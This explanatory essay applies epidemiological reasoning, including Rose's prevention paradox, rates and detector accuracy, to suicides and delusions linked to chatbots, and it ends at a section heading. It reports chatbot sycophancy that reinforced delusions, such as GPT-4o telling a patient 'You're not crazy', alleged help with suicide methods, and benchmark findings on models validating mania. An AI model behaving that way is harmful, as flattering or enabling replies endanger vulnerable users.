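# Rare severe harms from chatbots at population scale, and the prevention paradox

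## The reported harms and the rates used to measure them

More than a billion people now use chatbots, mostly for everyday tasks, but some also turn to them for company or for advice when they are struggling. A small number of users have died by suicide or developed delusions after long conversations with a chatbot. How AI companies should reason about these harms depends partly on the risk to each user and the number of users. If 1 user in 100,000 is harmed each year, that is 1,000 people for a service with 100 million users and 10,000 for one with a billion. If a company halves each user's risk while growing from 100 million users to a billion, the number of people harmed each year still rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

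In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a preventive measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person in it. He called this the prevention paradox. Likewise, an exposure can injure thousands of people even though the risk to each person is very small.

### The growth of ChatGPT

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, the people who use a service at least once in a week. ChatGPT had 700 million in the summer of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Samaa TV. Later that year OpenAI reported more than 800 million. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the number above 900 million as of February 27, 2026. On July 31 the company announced a billion active users across all its products, including the programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has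 more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On September 29 it reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

So the user base grew by about 70% in little more than a year. To keep the number of people harmed from rising, OpenAI would have had to cut the risk per user by about 42%. Between February and September 2026, it would have had to cut that risk by a quarter.

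These calculations are rough. A weekly count leaves out some occasional ChatGPT users, so the number of users over a year must be larger. It also counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who talks to the program through the night, and the cases that doctors and lawyers have described mostly involve heavy use.

### Three cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and deepened his hopelessness, whereas a trusted person might have steered him to professional help. They also argue that OpenAI has the technology to cut off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.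 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their legal claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had written that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming everyone else, including Adam for breaking the terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the parents'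 complaint had quoted only selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

Both sides accept that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they disagree about how the conversations affected him. OpenAI's two strongest facts do not settle that. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But people with such a history are also the people whom a bad conversation could most easily push toward suicide. The 100 referrals suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, but they don't show what else it wrote in between.

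In another high-profile lawsuit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and helped direct them at her. According to police, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in early August 2025 at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut (Fortune, 2025).

Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court. Its lawyers claim that ChatGPT persuaded him that his mother was trying to kill him, and that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with the program. But they also write that he had struggled with alcohol and was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world they accuse ChatGPT of building. The Answer San Diego reported these details in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. On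 April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal suit to run alongside the state one. He reasoned in part that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide are not necessarily the same question, but he did not rule on either.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a case with better evidence, in which nobody died. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old female medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that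 it could never replace him, but it also produced a long list of his online traces and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She left after seven days on an antipsychotic drug, free of delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." Her delusions returned three months after the first episode, when she had slept poorly on a trip, and she spent three more days in the hospital.

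The symptoms, treatment and chat logs are all on record here, and the doctors read the logs themselves, but the cause is still uncertain. If a symptom disappears when an exposure stops and returns when it resumes, doctors normally take that as a hint that the exposure matters. But the antipsychotic, the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot use all changed at around the same time, so the relapse doesn't show which of them mattered. Pierre and colleagues claim only that new psychosis *can* emerge during immersive chatbot use. They list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, as one of the warning signs. Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis," which is not a diagnosis. "Chatbot-linked delusions" is a more careful name for delusions that began or worsened during chatbot use, because it doesn't imply that the chatbot caused them.

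### Where the lawsuits stand

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, Fortune (2025) reported. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge joined 13 cases, including those of Raine and Soelberg's mother, into one coordinated proceeding, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the suits share. In its February update, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because, it said, first filings often leave out much of what happened.

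By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on December 1, 2026. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that conversations with ChatGPT had made the boy believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

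A central dispute before Judge Ethan Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If so, the strict rules of product liability do not apply, and the families must rely on other claims such as negligence. Press coverage up to December 1, 2026 reports no verdict on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Such a case depends on what the company promised as well as what its product did.

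Dividing 33 lawsuits by 1.2 billion users would be a poor measure of risk. Some plaintiffs are alive, the two deaths in Greenwich led to suits in two different courts, and a family can sue only if it finds the conversations and then a lawyer.

### The rates

To define these rates, suppose that a chatbot service has one million users and that 200 of them have a first episode of psychosis during a year.

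*Incidence* is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period. Here it is 200 per million per year, or 20 per 100,000.

*Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a condition, or shows a sign of it, at or during a stated time. If 3,000 of the million users are living with psychosis on March 1, most of whom fell ill years ago, the prevalence that day is 0.3%. People often confuse prevalence with incidence, and the error can be large. Someone who is ill all year is at most one new case, but is counted in all 52 weekly prevalences. OpenAI's published figures on users in crisis are weekly prevalences, so multiplying them by 52 does not give the number of people in crisis over a year.

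*Risk per user* is the chance that one user suffers the harm over the period. Here it is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000 a year. This is an average, and it may differ from almost every user's actual risk. Suppose 10,000 of the users have a history of serious mental illness and 100 of the 200 cases occur among them. Their risk is 1 in 100, while everyone else's is 1 in 9,900.

*Total harm* is the risk per user multiplied by the number of users, which is again 200 people. If the number of users doubles and the risk per user falls by half, total harm stays at 200. If the risk falls by only a third, total harm rises to about 267.

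*Relative risk* compares the risk among people exposed to something with the risk the same people would have without it. Suppose 160 of these users would have had a first episode even if the chatbot had never existed. The relative risk is then 200 divided by 160, or 1.25.

*Excess cases* are the cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If the chatbot prevents no episodes, there are 40 excess cases, a fifth of all cases, a share epidemiologists call the attributable fraction. If it prevents some, the subtraction gives only the net change. For example, 60 cases caused and 20 prevented would also leave a difference of 40.

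The remaining terms describe detectors, the software that companies use to spot users in trouble. Suppose that 1,000 of the million users are in crisis in a given week. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a detector flags, so a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, so a detector with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, or 9,990 people.

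| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All users | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who really are cases. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Although the detector scores very well on the first two measures, about eleven of every twelve people it flags are not in crisis. Non-cases outnumber cases by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. With 1.2 billion users and the same rates, the detector would raise about 12 million false alarms a week. Raising specificity to 99.9% would lift the positive predictive value to about 47%. If the condition were ten times rarer, less than 1% of the people flagged by the original detector would be cases.

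### When a linked case is an excess case

News reports say that a death is "linked to" a chatbot when the person had used one, usually a lot, and the conversations bear on the death. An excess case is one that would not have happened without the chatbot. The lawyers for Soelberg's estate make this claim with the words "but for." A transcript alone cannot establish the claim, because it records only what happened with the chatbot present.

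With enough users, many links between chatbot use and harm will arise by coincidence. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year whether or not chatbots exist. Among 1.2 billion users, that makes 120,000 deaths a year, and some of these people will have told ChatGPT how they felt simply because so many people confide in it. Now suppose that the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth, to 11 in 100,000. The total becomes 132,000, including 12,000 excess deaths, which is the rate of 1 in 100,000 given at the beginning. Although 12,000 is a large number of people, only one in eleven of the suicides among users would be an excess death. A court that knew only these rates, and had to decide whether the chatbot more likely than not caused each death, would have to answer no in all 132,000 cases and would be wrong in 12,000 of them.

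Courts and doctors know more than the rates, and the details of a case can change the odds that a chatbot caused the illness. A first psychotic episode soon after heavy use began is more suspicious than a relapse in someone who has been ill for decades. The content of a delusion is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person on the edge of psychosis may build a delusion out of whatever is at hand. A delusion that involves ChatGPT shows where the material came from, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway. The count of excess cases also depends on the period it covers, since an episode that a chatbot brings forward by six months may add to this year's figures but not to a lifetime count. And if a chatbot makes an existing psychosis much worse, incidence won't reflect the harm, because it counts only new cases.

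The error can go the other way too. If nobody opens the dead person's account, an excess death never becomes a linked one.

### Three ways to judge a company

A company that knew all these quantities would still have to decide which of them to answer for. One option is to answer for risk per user. On this view, a service improves when it becomes safer for each user, and growth in the number of users is no more a fault than growth in the number of airline passengers. A second option is what Rose called the population strategy, which is to lower risk a little for everyone, for instance by making the model less sycophantic in every conversation. People at ordinary risk are so numerous that they may account for many of the cases. A third option, which Rose called the high-risk strategy, is to try to find the users most at risk and protect them with detectors, alerts to relatives or limits on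 what the model will discuss.

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts that nobody has established yet. If very few cases occur, or if chatbots cause few of them, a falling risk per user may be all that can reasonably be expected. If chatbots also prevent suicides, a restriction that looks cautious could lead to more deaths. The choice between Rose's two strategies depends on how unevenly the risk is distributed and how well detectors work. In the invented service, the 10,000 users with a history of serious illness accounted for 100 of the 200 cases. If they had accounted for 180, a company that could reliably identify them would have little reason to change the chatbot for anyone else. But even perfect protection for this group would leave nine-tenths of the harm in place if it accounted for only 20 cases.

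## The case for judging safety by risk per user

Suppose a chatbot with a billion users causes 1,000 deaths a year, and a smaller one with a million users causes 50. The larger company would get most of the press coverage, although each user of the smaller service runs fifty times the risk. If the larger company closed and all its users moved to the smaller service, they would suffer 50,000 deaths a year instead of 1,000. A regulator who looked only at each company's total deaths would have encouraged that move.

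Defenders of the per-user standard say that anything an eighth of humanity uses will turn up in many tragedies, just as phones and search engines do. A raw count of tragedies therefore mostly measures popularity. A company owes each user a product that is safer than it was before, and preferably safer than whatever that person would use instead.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Roytburg (2025), in *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, cites a World Health Organization figure of about 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or about 13,800 a week. A billion people are a little less than an eighth of humanity, so if a billion chatbot users died by suicide at the average rate, there would be roughly 1,700 deaths among them every week, even if chatbots had no effect. For the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, the figure is about 2,000.

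Altman made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He started from 15,000 suicides a week, assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, and got 1,500 a week. Both of his inputs were slightly high. Using the WHO's figure and the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had that summer gives about 1,200.

Both calculations treat users as a random sample of humanity, which they are not. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and few of them die by suicide or use chatbots. Leaving them out raises the expected number of suicides among a billion users from 1,700 a week to about 2,250. Older people, who have high suicide rates in many countries, probably use chatbots less than the young, which lowers the number. The mix of countries matters at least as much. If users died by suicide at roughly the American rate of 14 per 100,000 a year,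 the expected number would be about 2,700 a week. It is also unclear whether people in despair use chatbots more than other people do. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 a week.

Neither calculation accounts for what these people discussed with the chatbot. Altman did not address this when he went from 1,500 users who died to 1,500 people who might have talked to ChatGPT while suicidal. Some of them will have used it only for unrelated tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet. Even if only one in ten had mentioned suicide, we would expect about 170 such deaths a week among a billion users by coincidence alone, or nearly 9,000 a year, and many of the transcripts would be distressing to read. OpenAI faces 33 lawsuits, and that number could grow a hundredfold without showing that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

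The same baseline could also hide a real effect. If chatbots raised their users' risk by 3%, about 2,600 more people would die each year among a billion users, but nobody could detect the increase in the total because the uncertainty about the baseline is many times larger. The coincidence calculation is a good reason not to treat a list of deaths as proof of harm, but it can't show that chatbots are harmless, because it is based on the assumption that they have no effect.

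Altman did not offer the number as a defense. He said, "We probably didn't save their lives," according to Roytburg, and wondered whether ChatGPT could have said something better or been more proactive.

### Fragile users and base rates

Altman sounded more defensive when Elon Musk, responding to a post that tied ChatGPT to at least nine deaths, told people not to let their loved ones use it. "Almost a billion people use it," Altman replied, adding that some might be in very fragile mental states. He complained that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and sometimes too relaxed, and said it was "genuinely hard" to protect vulnerable users while letting everyone benefit. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, accused him of almost dismissing the deaths as an inevitable result of popularity. Altman is right that a service of this size will have many fragile users,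 but the lawsuits are about what ChatGPT wrote to them, which its size doesn't explain.

In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025), who calls himself a critic of AI, applied the argument to delusions in more detail. He was responding to articles about people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was God. He started with the 24 million people who have schizophrenia and the 40 million who have bipolar disorder. From published estimates of how many of them have religious delusions, he calculated a total of 12 to 18 million people, and he used the higher figure because other disorders also cause such delusions. That is 1 in 444 people worldwide. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include about 2.25 million people who were already prone to religious delusions.

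Masley then assumed, from the press coverage, that 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God. That is 1 user in 100,000, which he didn't find surprising. If thousands of YouTube viewers thought that God was speaking to them through recommended videos, he wrote, nobody would expect YouTube to have prevented it. He argued that such reports multiplied in April and May of 2025 because ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled at around that time, so any community of deluded users should have doubled too. He warned that his numbers were very rough guesses, but part of his case didn't depend on them. He wanted companies to treat him as an adult who can ask a chatbot to play God if he likes.

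His comparison shows that 10,000 is small beside 2.25 million, but it would be just as small if chatbots had caused all 10,000 delusions. The question that matters is whether people prone to delusions fall ill more often when they use chatbots, and his figures don't measure that. They also leave out people like the 26-year-old patient at UCSF, who had never had psychosis or mania.

His point about growth is more useful because it can be tested. If popularity explains the reports, cases should rise in proportion to users, and a faster rise would mean there is another cause. Press reports are poor evidence for this test, since journalists look harder for a kind of story once it is in the news.

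### Whether the replies have improved

The per-user standard also requires that each user be safer than before. OpenAI's main evidence for this is an update to GPT-5 that it deployed on October 3, 2025, and described later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies in three kinds of conversation, and asked outside clinicians to review the guides. It then measured how often the model's replies departed from them.

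| Kind of conversation | Cut in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Cut in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Compliance on hard tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns use different baselines. For live traffic, OpenAI compared the update with the August 15 version of GPT-5, and for the hard tests, with an earlier version of GPT-5. The clinicians, who read more than 1,800 replies, compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the hard test conversations because the model was likely to fail on them, so an 8% failure rate there does not mean that 8% of ordinary replies to people with psychosis are bad. For live traffic, the post gives the size of the reduction but not the starting rate, so readers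 can't work out how many bad replies remained.

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive of the three because OpenAI's software did not produce them. Still, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, where rating by coin toss would produce 50% agreement.

OpenAI has since developed a broader, open benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts, which it presented on September 23 in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, which graders score against 5,262 weighted criteria, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). The conversations range from non-acute problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers and caregivers. OpenAI said it chose this wide range because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. In October it included the benchmark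 in its safety report on two new models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), along with tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. The breadth has a drawback for judging rare severe harms, because the average score over all 1,215 conversations could rise if a model became better at discussing everyday stress, even if it handled people in danger no differently.

Outside testers have also found large improvements. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published tests of 77 model versions from eight companies. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o,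 Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Those older figures count against Masley's claim, made when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, that ChatGPT would say crazy things only to users who wrestled with it. Transluce did design many of its users as difficult cases, and it could reach the older models only through the developer interface, so people using the ChatGPT app may have seen something different. But delusional users do not have to wrestle much with a model that goes along with most of them. Among the newest models, the one most likely to reinforce a delusion or mania was about eighteen times as likely to do so as the least likely.

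The remaining cases are harder to classify. A model may now urge a user to seek help and, in the same reply, write the suicide-themed story or farewell note the user asked for, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios.

Models are also better at avoiding bad replies than at taking the initiative. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated patients. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment but 79.9 for risk exploration, which means asking the questions that would reveal how much danger a person is in. The worst configuration scored 22.1 on risk exploration. GeekWire reported a similar finding from the company mpathic, which rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the best model at avoiding harm, although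 evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough.

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, according to research TIME reported in October (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same study, in which the company Scale AI tested 25 models. In about 35% of conversations, the models recognized the distress but did not point the user to a resource such as a hotline. Referrals became less likely as conversations grew longer. Voss also describes a September test by another company, Vals AI, in which popular chatbots made safety errors in nearly 30% of conversations with simulated teenagers. An article from Northeastern University gives a failure rate of 81% for ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on sensitive mental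 health questions.

Failure rates range from almost zero to 81%, in large part because testers define failure differently. A model that responds warmly to a suicidal user without endorsing suicide still fails Scale AI's test if it never mentions a hotline. It isn't clear how much that omission matters. Kelly Zuromski, a researcher at the nonprofit Crisis Text Line, has pointed out that it's uncertain who follows through on a referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

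The simulated users are another weak point. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues asked clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations for a test called VERA-MH. The clinicians agreed well with one another (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and an automated judge agreed with their consensus slightly better (0.81). But the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. So graders can tell safe replies from unsafe ones fairly reliably, but it is less certain that real people in crisis talk like the simulated users.

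### From better replies to fewer deaths

All this evidence concerns what the models write. The main objection to basing the per-user case on it is that compliance with a company's own taxonomy does not show that deaths or delusions have fallen. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often faults such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

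The gap matters because a user's risk depends not only on the quality of the replies but also on how likely that person is to bring a crisis to the chatbot and how much damage a bad reply does. If three times as many users began to confide suicidal thoughts, a 65% cut in the rate of bad replies would leave the average user slightly more exposed to them than before. Some bad replies are also more dangerous than others. Suppose that 1,000 replies a week break the guidelines, that 50 of them could push someone toward suicide, and that the rest merely leave out a hotline. The company could achieve its 65% cut without preventing any of the 50 most dangerous replies.

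Improving a measure linked to harm does not always reduce the harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial later found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more often than those on a placebo. There is no sign that safer chatbot replies increase harm in this way. But the patient at UCSF relapsed while using GPT-5, even though she found it harder to manipulate.

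Defenders of the per-user standard can reply that deaths are too rare to guide decisions about models. Among a million users of average risk, about seven die by suicide in a month, so a new model that cut suicides by a tenth would prevent fewer than one death a month. A company would have to follow about 17 million users of each version for a year to detect that cut reliably. A 1% cut would still prevent almost 900 deaths a year among a billion users, but detecting it over a year would require about 1.8 billion users of each version, more than ChatGPT has. A company that waited for proof from death statistics would leave dangerous replies in place for years. Hospitals face the same problem and often track whether patients got the right treatment as well as how many died.

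They can also point out that the improvement doesn't depend on OpenAI's taxonomy alone. Transluce drew up its own definitions with more than 30 clinical experts and, using them, found a large drop in the worst behavior across several companies' models. Three of those companies helped Transluce under legal agreements, but it published the transcripts so that others can check the scores.

This argument justifies using the quality of replies as a guide while better evidence is lacking, and it suggests that a person in crisis is probably safer with a 2026 model than with GPT-4o. But a 65% cut in bad replies doesn't show that risk per user fell by 65%, or by any specific smaller amount. Even if that risk did fall, the total harm could still rise as the user base grows. A study confined to users who had discussed suicide would need far fewer people than a study of all users, because a much larger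 share of them die. Its main difficulty would be finding out who had died. Airlines can sensibly ask the public to judge them by deaths per passenger because investigators learn of nearly every crash. OpenAI can count its users and grade its model's replies, but it does not routinely learn when a user dies.

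## The case for lowering risk for every user

A company that accepts the per-user standard still has to decide whose risk to lower first. For heart disease, Geoffrey Rose argued for lowering everyone's risk. He gave his reasons in a lecture published in the British Medical Journal in 1981, in the paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), and in the book *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* (1992).

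### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Doctors learn to ask why this patient got this disease at this time. Rose thought this an excellent starting point, but he noticed that the answer may not explain why a disease is common. So he distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and another does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why one population has more illness than another.

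One of his examples was blood pressure in middle-aged Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied from man to man by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps for similar and mainly genetic reasons. But those reasons could not explain why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. The whole range of readings was higher in London, so the cause had to be something that acted on nearly everyone there.

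A cause is easy to miss when everyone is exposed to it. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The healthy would smoke as much as the sick and differ only in inherited susceptibility. *Public Health Classics*, a commentary on Rose, includes an imaginary scientist who objects that infected water would make nobody ill if nobody drank it. That is true, but it doesn't help people whose town has only one water supply.

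Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Most ChatGPT users get whichever model OpenAI has made the default. Suppose that model is too agreeable with all of them, and a researcher compares users who developed delusions with users who did not. She might well find more mental illness and lost sleep in the first group. She would have trouble finding an effect of sycophancy, because both groups were exposed to it. Altman's remark that some users are in very fragile mental states may explain which users fall ill, but it can't explain how many do. For that, someone has to compare different models, or the same population before and after a model changes. (Exposure does vary somewhat among users of one model, since some talk to it for five minutes and others all night, so comparing users is not hopeless.)

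### How a small shift can prevent many cases

Rose used data on residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to calculate that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. The change is modest for any one person, but it matters because it also lowers blood pressure in people whose pressure is dangerously high.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that users' readiness to trust a chatbot over other people follows a bell curve, and that only those more than four standard deviations above the average become deluded. Among a billion users, that is about 31,700 people. If a change to the product lowers everyone's trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, which hardly anyone would notice, the number falls by 35%, to about 20,700.

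The calculation assumes that the most trusting users shift as much as everyone else, and they may not. Rose had evidence on this point from alcohol use. *Public mental health from an international perspective* reports his finding that a population's average alcohol intake was closely correlated with its number of problem drinkers. A reduction of only 15 milliliters a week in the average was associated with a considerable fall in problem drinking. He compared a population's mental health to an iceberg, where the size of the visible tip depends on the size of the whole.

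Heavy drinkers may cut down when their friends do, because people drink in company and tend to copy one another. Nobody has shown that chatbot users influence one another in this way, and their conversations with chatbots are mostly private. But a chatbot company can change its product for nearly everyone with one update, whereas Rose's approach required persuading millions of people to change what they ate.

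### The prevention paradox

In his 1981 lecture, Rose imagined men changing their diets enough to lower their cholesterol by 10%. He estimated that by age 55 about one man in 50 would have avoided a heart attack. The other 49 would have eaten differently every day for 40 years and perhaps got nothing from it. This is the prevention paradox, in which a measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual."

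The paradox is much stronger for chatbots. At the rate used earlier, chatbots would harm 1 user in 100,000 each year, or 10,000 people among a billion. A change that prevented a fifth of this harm would spare 2,000 people a year, but only one user in 500,000. Even over 50 years of use, 9,999 of every 10,000 users would gain nothing.

Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* asks what we are measuring when we calculate one person's risk, and whether it is an independent quantity like blood pressure. A chatbot user's risk of 1 in 100,000 is an average over many people, and it changes if we average over a different group. It may be more accurate to say that a change meant to lower every user's risk does nothing for most users and a great deal for a few, whom nobody can identify before or afterward.

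People often confuse the prevention paradox with another of Rose's claims, that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose illustrated that claim with figures on Down's syndrome. NextGenU, a source of free online courses, uses the term for the paradox itself, while *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* uses it for the other claim.

| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births |
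|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 30 to 34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20% |
| 35 to 39 | 3.7 | 5% | 16% |
| 40 to 44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 11% |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 2% |

Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13%.

The prevention paradox is that a measure can do much for a population but little for each person in it. This can be true whether or not most cases come from people at ordinary risk. Suppose a rare disease strikes only people with a gene that nobody can test for. A measure given to everyone offers little to each person, even though every case comes from a small group at high risk. Most cases can also come from ordinary people without the paradox. If 20% of them get an illness, they may supply most of the cases, but each would want their risk halved. For chatbots,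 the paradox follows from the rarity of the harm, whoever suffers it. Whether most cases come from ordinary users depends on how unequal the risks are.

### A model with two groups of users

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and the other 98% are not, and that each vulnerable user has *r* times the risk of an ordinary one. (This relative risk compares two groups of users, rather than the same people with and without chatbots.) The vulnerable then contribute cases in proportion to 0.02 × *r*, and the rest in proportion to 0.98. The vulnerable group's share of all cases is

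0.02*r* / (0.02*r* + 0.98).

| Risk of a vulnerable user, relative to an ordinary one | Cases among the vulnerable 2% | Cases among the other 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 9% | 91% |
| 25 times | 34% | 66% |
| 49 times | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times | 67% | 33% |
| 500 times | 91% | 9% |

At 25 times the risk, ordinary users account for about two-thirds of the cases, and at 100 times, about one-third. The two groups contribute equally when 0.02 × *r* = 0.98, so the tipping point is *r* = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. Its value depends heavily on the size of the vulnerable group. It is 19 if 5% of users are vulnerable and 99 if 1% are. This is why the 1% of users with serious mental illness in the first section's invented service accounted for exactly half the cases.

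A relative risk of 49 is very high by the standards of heart disease. In a British project that Rose cited, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of the disease. Over five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men, so their risk was about six times that of the rest. They accounted for 12% of the heart attacks. Severe mental illness may separate people by risk much more sharply than cholesterol does, and the relative risk for chatbots could be higher or lower than 49.

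Even past the tipping point, where vulnerable users supply most of the cases, lowering everyone's risk can prevent more cases than a targeted program. Suppose again that there are 10,000 cases a year. A change to the model that cuts everyone's risk by 20% prevents 2,000. A program that finds 60% of the vulnerable users and halves their risk prevents 30% of the cases in their group. That is about 1,000 cases if their risk is 25 times higher than other users', 1,500 if it is 49 times higher and 2,000 if it is 100 times higher. The change for everyone therefore prevents more cases until the relative risk reaches about 100. If it cut risk by only 5%, it would prevent 500 cases, fewer than the targeted program prevents at a relative risk of 25.

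A company can prevent only excess cases, meaning those that would not have happened without the chatbot. If chatbots push only vulnerable users into psychosis, a redesign would not prevent any cases among ordinary users. But a change for everyone also reaches vulnerable users, without anyone having to identify them. Even if every excess case came from the 2%, a less sycophantic model could be the best protection for those whom detectors miss. A screen for past psychosis or mania, for example, would have missed the UCSF patient.

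### Rose's reasoning applied to suicide

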